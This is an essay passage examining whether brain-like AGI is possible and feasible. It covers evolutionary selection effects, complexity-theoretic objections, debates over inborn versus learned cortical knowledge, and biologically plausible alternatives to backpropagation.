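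The timing of evolution's steps provides another clue. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among the few people who succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, because anyone who took much longer on one of them failed to finish within the hour. Similarly, the hard steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over the period in which a planet could support life.

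If each of n steps would normally take longer than that whole period, the chance of completing them all by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. Among planets that succeed before time T, when they become uninhabitable, the share that succeed by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets where it evolved would have reached it that early. With fifty hard steps, about one in 70,000 would have. This suggests that there were only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one fell in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

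However, the calculation limits only the number of steps, not their difficulty. One step could have odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and still fit the calculation. The physicist Brandon Carter saw the Earth's history as a sign that intelligence is rare. If intelligence normally evolved quickly, people would probably have appeared much earlier, and it would be a coincidence if the typical time it takes to evolve matched the lifetime of a star. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably far longer than planets last.

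Shulman and Bostrom seem right that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution without destroying it. But the effect also helps the case for brain-like AGI. If intelligence is very hard to find (Hard Intelligence), Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ operations is far too low, because it counts only the search on one planet where evolution succeeded and ignores the failures elsewhere. Engineers who start from nothing would then have little hope, while those who study the brain could examine what the search found. Hard Intelligence is therefore a stronger reason to copy the brain than Non-hard Intelligence is. It would also make copying riskier, because a nearly correct design might not work at all.

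### The proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

A more direct challenge comes from computer science. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept the possibility claim but argue that no feasible amount of computation could produce a human-like mind by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions:

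1. Human thought is a form of computation, so some program could behave as people do.
2. The engineer can draw error-free samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the length of s.
3. The engineer can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The resulting program A must fit within a memory limit, K.
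4. For each situation, a set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like.
5. The method succeeds if, with a non-negligible chance, it finds a program that beats guessing by a non-negligible margin ε(n):

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

"Non-negligible" means at least 1/nᵈ for some constant d, for large n. If half of all possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 50% of the time, and a program has to do only slightly better. A method is tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

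The proof works by contradiction. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara showed that the Perfect-vs-Chance problem is intractable, given standard assumptions. In this problem, a solver receives samples from a distribution of questions with yes-or-no answers. The solver must decide whether a short, fast program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, given that one of these is true.

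Suppose a fast method for learning human-like behaviour existed. Someone could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the programs it produced on fresh samples. If the best program clearly beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise it would not. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the fast method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", whose likeness to people breaks down under careful testing.

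Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the mistake to the distribution D. Van Rooij and colleagues set up the problem with D describing human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strange distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, without any contradiction. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can do, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

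The same reasoning would imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Human behaviour, like images, has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves. A learner with a suitable inductive bias can exploit such structure, as convolutional networks do with images.

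Guerzhoy considers a way to repair the proof. People can follow complicated algorithms, including encryption, with pen and paper, so a record of human behaviour might contain patterns that no learner could discover. But if the record includes the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If it omits the steps and the secret key, the learner's failure is unsurprising and is weak evidence about intelligence. He claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) raises a similar objection to arguments of this type, which establish the difficulty of the worst cases but not of typical ones.

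The objection succeeds, and existing systems make it more convincing. An LLM predicts the next token of ordinary human text far more accurately than random guessing, which would be right about once in 100,000 tries. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become longer and more complex, so success at one length doesn't refute it. But they would then need evidence that human behaviour becomes unlearnable as situations grow, which the theorem doesn't provide.

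Even a repaired proof would have little bearing on brain-like AGI. The theorem does cover a learning method modelled on the cortex if its task is to reproduce human behaviour from samples of that behaviour. But the goal of AGI is capability, and a machine that ran a company better than any person could fail the theorem's test because its decisions were not human-like. Designers of brain-like AI could also use anatomy and recordings of neurons, which are not samples of behaviour, and a whole-brain emulation would start from a brain scan.

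Children are also a problem for any such proof. They learn to behave like the people around them from limited data, so a theorem that ruled out every way of doing this would imply that children can't do it either. Its defenders could answer that evolution gives children a head start. In that case, the right inductive bias makes the problem manageable, and copying the brain's inductive bias is much of what supporters of brain-like AGI propose.

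### Living tissue

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue more broadly in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence. In their view, engineers could succeed only by emulating the brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. They consider such a model impossible because the brain is a complex system. Its behaviour, they say, depends on a long history, averages lose essential information about it, and small errors in a model grow exponentially. According to the University at Buffalo, where Smith teaches, the two think that engineers can't build a machine to rival even a crow.

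Landgrebe and Smith describe machines as inanimate things without living cells. To engineer life, they argue, people would have to model all the parts that keep an organism alive, and those parts are complex systems too. This difficulty may explain why nobody can build a cell from a mathematical description, but it doesn't show that thinking requires cells. John Searle, a philosopher who doubted that computers could understand anything, observed that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) classes cognition with calculation because both deal in information.

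Rapaport also separates two claims that the book tends to conflate. One is that no known mathematics can fully model complex systems, and the other is that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim but mostly give evidence for the weaker one. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the view that the necessary mathematics will never arrive.

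AGI does not need a perfect model either. Human drivers handle traffic with a very incomplete understanding of it, and a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than they do. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the steps a system takes, from simulation, which only has to match the system's results. For most purposes AGI could be a simulation, and its results would only have to fall within the wide range of human ability.

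The growth of small errors matters even less than he suggests. If somebody could make an exact physical copy of a person, tiny disturbances would soon make the two brains diverge, and neither could be used to predict the other, but both would still be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that nobody can forecast a particular brain in detail. This would be a serious problem for an emulation that had to do exactly what the original person would have done, but brain-like AGI does not have to match any particular person.

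Their predictions about language have held up poorly. They argued that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation, and gave failing to understand a pun as an example of the mistakes it would make. LLMs now routinely explain puns, though they still make mistakes in conversation, as people do.

### Bodies and societies

The case for a body has better experimental support. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with kittens raised in the dark. For a few hours a day, the kittens went in pairs into a lit carousel, where one walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid a steep drop, but the passengers did not. To learn these responses, the kittens had to connect what they saw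 with their own movements.

However, the passengers caught up after about two days of running free, and the skills they had lacked were skills of movement. Abstract thought seems to need much less from the body. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who had cerebral palsy and could control little besides his head and eyes, typed with a stick attached to his forehead and won the Whitbread Book of the Year award for 1987. He could still see, hear and feel, so his case doesn't show that a mind can develop without a body. LLMs have produced new mathematics without a robot body or a simulator, but an AI that has to work in a kitchen will probably need experience of acting, which either could provide.

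Society's contribution to human intelligence is harder to dismiss. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language, spoken or signed. They had jobs, handled money and lived among people who count, but they could not reliably match a set of more than three objects with another set of the same size. They had ordinary human brains but lacked a skill that most children have by the age of six.

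The sufficiency claim therefore needs an amendment, because the human example shows that a brain can reach general intelligence when it grows up among people who pass on their language and knowledge. The same brain on its own might not meet any of the usual definitions of AGI. The need to learn from others is only a modest obstacle for a machine that can read and share what it learns. But a brain-like machine would also need whatever lets children learn so much from other people, since chimpanzees raised in human homes heard much the same speech as children do and never came close to mastering a language.

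## How much of human intelligence is learned and how much is inborn

Children must bring something to language learning that chimpanzees lack. It could be a better general method of learning, or knowledge and instincts that evolution built in. If a general learning method accounts for most of human intelligence, developers of brain-like AGI have fairly little to copy, and experience can supply the rest. If evolution also supplied much of what people know about objects, numbers and other minds, a machine with the same learning method might still fall short.

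An inborn learning method is easy to confuse with inborn content. The method includes the brain's overall layout and the rules for how synapses change, while content is anything a brain knows or can usefully do without having learned it. Tests on newborns don't always isolate inborn content, because learning starts before birth. In 1986 Anthony DeCasper and Melanie Spence reported that newborns preferred a story their mothers had read aloud daily in the last six weeks of pregnancy to one they had never heard, a preference that genes can't have specified.

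### The learning-from-scratch hypothesis

In *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain*, part of his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He means that the signals these regions send at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning. The cortex (in which he includes the hippocampus) and the striatum make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. The main exceptions are the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which work from birth.

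A region that learns from scratch can still inherit its learning rules, a wiring plan and settings such as how fast each part learns, so this isn't the old idea of a blank slate. Byrnes would still call it learning from scratch if 50,000 patches of cortex had 50,000 different learning algorithms, though he doubts that they do. Such a region can even learn behaviour that most people would call innate. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but doesn't encode how to sing one. The rest of the brain could learn how by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with much the same song.

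The hypothesis is also compatible with instincts. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Some inborn circuits also change with experience. One in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins, but it works like a counter in a computer program, and enlarging it wouldn't help it learn anything else.

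The volume of a brain region is a poor measure of how much of its design evolution supplied. Even a tenth of a human brain weighs about 140 grams, more than 300 times as much as a mouse's whole brain. An Asterisk magazine essay that supports Byrnes's picture cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if most evolved, special-purpose design were in those regions and the cortex were left to learn. The essay still calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

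### Byrnes's evidence

Byrnes gives four lines of evidence and puts the most weight on overall fit. For years he has assumed the hypothesis is true and tried to use it to explain facts from neuroscience and psychology. He expected to get stuck quickly if he was wrong, but he keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. This is a good reason for him to continue, but it should persuade others much less, since explaining known facts is easier than predicting new ones.

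Newborns' behaviour provides a more direct test. If the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless, anything useful a newborn does must come from other regions, unless the baby learned it in the womb.

Byrnes also relies on cortical uniformity, the idea that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. If one algorithm handles everything from vision to language, the differences between areas must come largely from what each one has learned, just as a transformer can learn to produce text, images or music. He accepts that the cortex is not perfectly uniform. One map divides it into 180 areas, and the number of layers varies. He treats these variations as different settings of one algorithm, partly because the transition from three-layered to six-layered cortex is gradual.

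Areas of cortex that look alike could still, in principle, inherit different content in the strengths of their synapses, just as two LLMs with the same design can have entirely different weights. The genome is far too small to set more than a tiny fraction of those strengths one by one, but it could encode general rules that bias them.

The fourth line of evidence concerns tiny neurons called granule cells, of which the cerebellum has about 50 billion. Each one combines a few nearby inputs, apparently at random. Suppose a cell takes 4 inputs from 100 nearby fibres. It could end up with any of

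100 × 99 × 98 × 97 / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 3.9 million combinations

If chance determines what a particular cell's signal means, genes can't specify what to do with that signal, so the next layer of neurons has to learn which cells are useful. Byrnes notes that even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure.

This argument is strong for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where only some areas have such cells. Also, even if neighbouring cells differ at random, their larger-scale organisation could be inborn. For example, if a whole cluster receives signals about one part of the body, the cluster's average activity means something even though no single cell's activity does.

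Byrnes is confident that he is right but unsure whether neuroscientists agree. He thinks most have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. When he asked one veteran of the field for an up-to-date review of the evidence, the veteran recommended a book about 25 years old. Byrnes thinks the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly probably agrees with him, and the evolutionary psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby probably disagree.

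### The case for inborn knowledge

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador takes nearly the opposite view in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), arguing that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

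Zador also explains why evolution should favour such behaviour. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to reach the same level, more of the first species will survive to breed. Learning is an advantage only if it eventually leads to better performance, or if the world changes too fast for genes to keep up.

Most of these examples don't contradict Byrnes, because the brainstem might produce the behaviour. He objects that Zador's paper treats the brain as a single unit and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ in how much is inborn. Zador's best mammalian example is the hippocampus, where place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a young rat explores outside its nest. Each map is learned, using an inborn tendency to form maps that Zador calls a scaffold.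 This is close to what Byrnes means by an inborn method and layout. Zador also grants that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring.

The two differ more over what follows for AI. Zador thinks human abilities are so specialised that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match them, which is a version of the necessity claim. In 2019 he pointed out that neural networks were nowhere near a four-year-old's command of language. LLMs have since surpassed that level without any inborn structure for grammar, although they needed far more text than a child ever hears. His other examples, such as stalking prey and loading a dishwasher, support his argument better.

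Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that infants are born with separate systems for objects, agents and their goals, number, and space, which she calls "core knowledge". In a 2009 experiment by Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues, newborns heard groups of 4 or 12 syllables and then saw pictures of 4 or 12 objects. They looked longer when the number of objects matched the number of syllables. They did not reliably do so when the numbers were 4 and 8, so any inborn sense of number is crude.

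Other parts of core knowledge may be learned early in life. When four-month-olds see the two ends of a rod moving together behind a block, they seem to perceive a single rod. Alan Slater and colleagues reported in 1990 that newborns seemed to perceive two separate pieces. However, a later study with a different kind of motion found that newborns could also perceive a single rod. Byrnes points out that even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

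Experiments on chicks can rule out most of that learning. In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara had newly hatched chicks imprint on a triangle partly covered by a bar. The chicks later approached a whole triangle in preference to one with a piece missing. This is good evidence that chicks inherit a tendency to see partly hidden objects as whole. It doesn't show that the human cortex starts with the same tendency, because a chick's brain has no six-layered cortex.

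Cosmides and Tooby go further than Spelke and propose many inborn modules for particular problems. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Fewer than a quarter usually solve the abstract version, but 65% to 80% succeed when breaking the rule means taking a benefit without meeting the condition for it. Cosmides and Tooby infer that the mind has an inborn module for catching cheats. But their subjects were adults with years of practice at spotting cheats, so the result can't show whether the skill was inborn.

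Brenden Lake and colleagues turned this tradition into advice for engineers in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that machines need "start-up software", such as an intuitive grasp of physics and of people's goals, and should build causal models from reusable parts. They took no position on whether children inherit these abilities or learn them very early, so a machine that learned intuitive physics from video would satisfy their proposal.

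### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The most famous test of whether the cortex starts with fixed content comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. The researchers worked with newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature. Most sensory signals reach the cortex through the thalamus. The researchers cut off the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus and removed some of the optic nerve's usual targets. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

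In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that many cells in this rewired cortex responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in visual cortex do. Neighbouring cells responded best to similar angles, although the arrangement was less orderly than in normal visual cortex.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then asked what the animals experienced. They rewired one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light that only the normal hemisphere could detect. When a light appeared on the side that the rewired hemisphere covered, the ferrets went to the spout for light. They kept doing so after the researchers destroyed the remaining visual pathway in that hemisphere, but stopped after the researchers also destroyed its auditory cortex.

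These results are strong evidence that auditory cortex can process more than sound. There is similar evidence in humans. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made people who had been blind from an early age misread Braille.

The ferret experiments separate content from method better than most, but not completely. Auditory and visual cortex might inherit the same starting circuits, suited to both hearing and vision. A ferret's eyes open about a month after birth, and before then spontaneous waves of activity sweep across its retina, which could train the cortex before the animal sees anything. Telling the angle of a line is also very different from the kind of knowledge Spelke has in mind.

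### What a newborn's cortex can do

In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that the cortex can't yet control a newborn's movements. Most of their direct evidence comes from animals. In kittens younger than 60 days, electrical stimulation of the motor cortex produced movement at only 5% of the sites tested. Kittens reach the adult figure, about 67%, at 81 to 90 days. In rats, simple movements such as extending the wrist first appear at about 25 days. Before then the motor cortex works as a sensory area, and at 20 days its cells fire after a limb moves rather than before.

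Human babies fit the pattern. A stroke in the cortex can paralyse an adult immediately, but babies who have a similar stroke around birth usually show no disability until they are at least six months old. Blumberg and Adolph conclude that the cortex begins to control movement at about three to six months, and that the brainstem produces newborns' behaviour before then. In two-day-old kittens, stimulating the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain (the top of the brainstem), moves the eyes, limbs, neck and whiskers.

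The evidence is thinner for eye movements, on which most experiments with infants depend. In a reply to critics, *Infant action and cognition* (2023), the pair acknowledge that they found no studies in any species that tested when in development stimulating the cortex begins to move the eyes. They had also written in their first paper that stimulating a newborn's motor cortex with magnetic pulses makes the newborn move, but in the reply they write that it activates the arm muscles without producing movement.

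If Blumberg and Adolph are right, Byrnes's prediction about newborns holds. But a late start doesn't prove learning, since puberty also begins years after birth and isn't learned. A cortex that can't yet move the body would count as useless under Byrnes's definition even if it already contained detailed knowledge it couldn't express. And if newborns really can match 4 syllables with 4 objects, they have some sense of number, which an engineer would have to reproduce or replace whichever part of the brain supplies it.

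An experiment that Blumberg and Adolph criticise shows why learning in the womb matters. Researchers put newborns on small skateboards and reported that babies of French mothers made more crawling movements when they heard French than when they heard English. They did not find the effect in babies of English-speaking mothers, so it may not be real. If it is, the babies must have learned before birth to respond more to French, since no gene distinguishes French from English.

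### Scans of infants' brains

Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, reply that the cortex may influence behaviour weakly from the start and then more strongly over the first year. They cite brain imaging that has found activity in all the major cortical networks, including those for language, attention and social understanding, in infants aged six months or younger. In one of the studies they cite, Heather Kosakowski and colleagues scanned infants aged two to nine months and found areas that responded selectively to faces, bodies and scenes, in the same places as in adults.

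In 2026 Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues reported brain scans of 130 awake two-month-olds looking at pictures from 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping trolleys. Patterns of activity in the visual cortex already differed between categories. Evolution can't have given babies a concept of shopping trolleys, so either the infants had learned general visual features very quickly or their cortex started with features that happen to distinguish many kinds of object. The babies had had two months of visual experience, so the scans can't rule out either explanation.

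Monkeys allow a cleaner test, because researchers can control what the animals see. Zador cites evidence that monkeys that have never seen faces prefer them on first sight. Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported in 2017 on three macaques whose human carers always hid their faces behind welding masks. The monkeys developed areas of cortex that responded to hands, but not the usual areas for faces, and they tended to look at hands instead of faces. The two findings conflict on whether the preference is inborn, but Arcaro's brain scans suggest that the cortex's specialisation for faces depends on seeing them.

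The location of the brain's face area may be inborn. In 2020 Frederik Kamps and colleagues scanned sleeping babies, who were 27 days old on average, and found that regions that later specialise in faces already had stronger links with one another than with regions that later specialise in scenes. An inherited wiring plan like this would explain why the face area develops in the same place in nearly everyone, without requiring inborn knowledge of what a face looks like.

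### Brain tissue that has never sensed anything

Brain organoids avoid the problem of early experience in a different way. These small pieces of brain tissue, grown from stem cells, have no eyes, ears or body. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded the activity of eight human organoids with chips that have 26,400 recording points.

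The organoids produced bursts of activity lasting a few hundred milliseconds. On average, 28% of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and their firing peaked in much the same order each time. The researchers found similar sequences in mouse organoids and in slices of cortex from young mice. They found none in flat cultures, made by separating mouse neurons and letting them reconnect in a thin layer. The sequences therefore seem to depend on how tissue organises itself as it grows in three dimensions.

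UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025) presents the result as a sign that the brain comes with instructions for understanding the world. That goes well beyond the data, because nobody has shown that any of these sequences represents an object, a place or anything else outside the tissue. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a review of the field, also describes organoid activity as immature and simplified compared with that of developed circuits. Tal Sharf, the senior author of the Santa Cruz study, offers a better comparison when he calls the patterns an operating system, which a new computer has before it holds any of its owner's documents. Byrnes's hypothesis allows for inborn structure of this kind.

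Neural organoids may still be able to learn without sensory input. *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks necessary for basic learning and memory*, by Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues, provides evidence that they have some of the machinery they would need. In five of the seven organoids that van der Molen and colleagues tracked, the share of neurons in the regular firing sequence fell with age, while the timing of those that remained became more consistent. This could be simple growth, or the synapses could have been adjusting to the organoid's own activity.

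To exclude learning altogether, an experimenter has to stop neurons from firing while the brain develops. Van der Molen and colleagues cite a 2024 study that did this in larval zebrafish by silencing the whole central nervous system with drugs. The fish could later swim along with moving patterns, as normal fish do. This is a very clear case of inborn skill, but zebrafish have nothing like a six-layered cortex, and the response relies mainly on circuits in and around the brainstem, where Byrnes expects to find inborn skills.

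### Inborn teaching signals

Even if the whole cortex learns from scratch, something has to influence what it learns. Byrnes thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he calls the steering subsystem, do this. The learning parts of squirrel and human brains have much the same structure, as Asterisk explains, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other. On this theory, the difference comes largely from inborn rewards and from what each species pays attention to. For example, newborn babies turn towards face-like patterns, probably with the help of the superior colliculus, and this gives the cortex plenty of faces to learn from.

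A small inborn cue can lead to a lot of knowledge. Asterisk describes a computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman (2012) that has no built-in concept of hands or gaze. It starts with a detector for events in which one moving thing sets another in motion. The first thing is usually a hand, so the model learns from these events what hands look like. It then learns to judge the direction of someone's gaze, based on the assumption that people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

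The sufficiency claim therefore requires more than copying the cortex. A brain-like machine would also need some of these teaching signals, or a substitute such as the text LLMs learn from, which already records much of what people find worth knowing. Byrnes partly accepts this, since he lists working out the brainstem and hypothalamus as a separate task from working out the cortex. According to Asterisk, he suspects that the brain has hundreds or even thousands of such signals. Many of them, such as the one for goosebumps, probably contribute little to intelligence, but nobody knows which ones a child needs.

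## What neuroscience knows about how the brain learns

Nobody can yet fully explain how the cortex turns the brain's inborn teaching signals into changes in its synapses, the step that designers of brain-like AGI most want to copy. Even a complete list of those signals would not explain it. Etter (2025) writes in *The brain as a blueprint* that the precise rule by which synapses change remains unknown. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) describe the science and engineering of learning as "still in its infancy".

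Neuroscientists understand some parts of learning well, especially certain dopamine signals. The feasibility claim depends on whether they also understand, or could soon understand, the parts that produce intelligence.

### The credit-assignment problem

When a tennis player misses a shot, only a minority of the brain's synapses contributed to the mistake. Working out which ones to change is called credit assignment. Mice can do this quickly. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* reports an experiment in which a single neuron in a mouse's motor cortex controlled the speed of a moving port that delivered a reward. Across 78 sessions with ten mice, performance improved clearly within the first 40 trials, or about seven minutes.

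The simplest way for the brain to learn would be to broadcast one signal everywhere and strengthen whichever synapses were active before a success. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) explains why this works badly in large networks. If a million synapses vary at random, each accounts for about a millionth of the variation in reward, so the effect of a useful change is very hard to tell from chance.

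Backpropagation avoids this by giving each neuron its own signal. Leaving out a factor for how responsive the neuron is, the signal for a neuron that feeds several others is

signal = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

where e₁ is the error of the first neuron it feeds and w₁ is the strength of the connection to it. A computer simply looks up the weights. In the brain, the error would have to come back along a different connection, because a synapse normally carries signals one way. If neuron A connects to neuron B with a strength of 0.7, B would need a connection back to A with a strength of exactly 0.7, and the two would have to stay equal as learning changed them. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight-transport problem. The cortex has many two-way connections, but nobody has found such precise matching. Chemicals do travel backwards along nerve fibres, though far too slowly to do the job.

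The brain is also unlike backpropagation in that it keeps perceiving and acting while it learns, whereas backpropagation holds a network's activity fixed while errors travel back through it. Backpropagation also requires a separate pathway for errors that doesn't disturb ordinary signals. Some older objections have weakened. One is that most neurons either excite or inhibit all their targets, while an artificial unit can excite some and inhibit others. Etter reports that artificial networks with the same restriction as neurons can learn just as efficiently if the inhibition is set up suitably.

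### Substitutes for backpropagation

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, *feedback alignment*, replaces the weights in the formula above with random numbers that never change. At first the resulting signals are almost unrelated to those of backpropagation. They become useful because the forward weights gradually adapt to the random ones.

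A chain with one hidden neuron is enough to see how. The input x reaches the hidden neuron through a weight w₀, so its activity is h = w₀x, and the output is wh. With an error e, a step size η and a fixed random number b, the two methods make these changes:

- Both change w by η × e × h.
- Backpropagation changes w₀ by η × w × e × x.
- Feedback alignment changes w₀ by η × b × e × x.

Suppose the input is 1, the target output is 1, b is 1, w₀ starts at 0, w starts at −0.2 and the step size is 0.1. Because w has the wrong sign, feedback alignment moves w₀ in the wrong direction, and the output gets slightly worse for a few steps. But the growth in h also increases w, which becomes positive on the seventh step. Now w has the same sign as b, so the random feedback moves w₀ in the right direction.

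On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Its error rate was still 2.4% after the researchers removed half of the forward and backward connections at random. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues tested feedback alignment and versions of *target propagation*, in which the feedback to each layer specifies the activity it should have produced. None could train large networks effectively on ImageNet, a harder task. According to Etter, a later method that copies only the sign of each forward weight has come close to backpropagation on ImageNet in some cases. The backward weights must still match the forward weights in sign, but this is much less matching than backpropagation needs.

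In *predictive coding*, each layer of a network predicts the activity of the next, and separate neurons signal the prediction errors. When the network receives the correct answer, it adjusts its activity to minimize the total squared error before any synapse changes. Each synapse then changes based on the activity and error at its two ends. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call this *prospective configuration*, because the network settles into the activity it should have after learning and then changes its weights to match.

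They give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but, because of an ear injury, hears nothing. In a minimal version, one hidden neuron receives the sight of the river and feeds both predictions, with every weight equal to 1. Backpropagation blames the hidden neuron for the missing sound and weakens its input, which also weakens the correct prediction of salmon. In predictive coding, the hidden neuron's activity first settles at 2/3. That reveals an error of +1/3 in the prediction of salmon, and the network strengthens that connection to compensate. With a step size of 0.3, the predictions change as follows:

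| | Sound of water | Smell of salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before learning | 1 | 1 |
| What the bear notices | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction after one step of backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Prediction after one step of predictive coding | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Backpropagation corrects the sound faster in this example, but it reduces the smell by 59% as much as it reduces the sound, compared with 18% under predictive coding. Song and colleagues report that predictive coding learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer network that classified images, and did better when learning from one example at a time.

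These tasks were fairly small. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) still describes the main challenge as getting such methods to work in networks of more than ten layers on data such as ImageNet, let alone in LLMs. The settling is also a problem for biological plausibility, since Bartunov and colleagues doubt that a brain that has to act in real time could wait for the network to settle.

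Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, find that engineers have invented many kinds of network but still train the largest ones with backpropagation or close variants of it. They suggest that hardware is partly responsible, because today's chips are better suited to large batches of uniform arithmetic than to scattered local updates. That could explain why local rules run slowly, but not why they were less accurate in Bartunov's tests.

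The brain may still use these methods despite the failures, since it may combine them with inherited wiring that the tests left out. But the failures do mean that an engineer who copied any published rule today would probably get a worse learner than one trained with backpropagation. If the brain's own rule turns out to approximate backpropagation, LLMs already have an equivalent, and any advantage of brain-like AI would have to come from something other than its learning rule.

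*Three-factor rules* are less ambitious and have better biological support. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, the synapse keeps a temporary trace of it. A chemical signal M, such as dopamine, arrives later and makes the change permanent:

change in weight = η × M × trace

If the trace fades with a time constant of one second, about 14% (e⁻²) of it is left when a reward comes two seconds later. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues found a similar time limit in slices of mouse striatum, where synaptic contact points grew only if dopamine arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the activity.

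A three-factor rule explains how a synapse can change in response to a reward that comes later. But if M is the same everywhere, the rule has all the problems of a broadcast signal. *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment* models a compromise in which only a few simulated neurons receive feedback directly. The neuromodulator then spreads to their neighbours, so different parts of the network get different signals. Nobody has shown that the cortex solves the credit assignment problem this way.

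### Teaching signals in dendrites

Neurons receive most of their input on branches called dendrites. In the cortex's main excitatory cells, the basal dendrites lie near the cell body and receive much of the incoming sensory information. The apical dendrites reach towards the brain's surface, where feedback from other areas arrives. Several theories hold that teaching signals arrive in the apical dendrites, which would let the neuron keep working while it learns. A recent review, *Local processors*, describes one version, in which a mismatch between basal and apical inputs serves as a local error signal.

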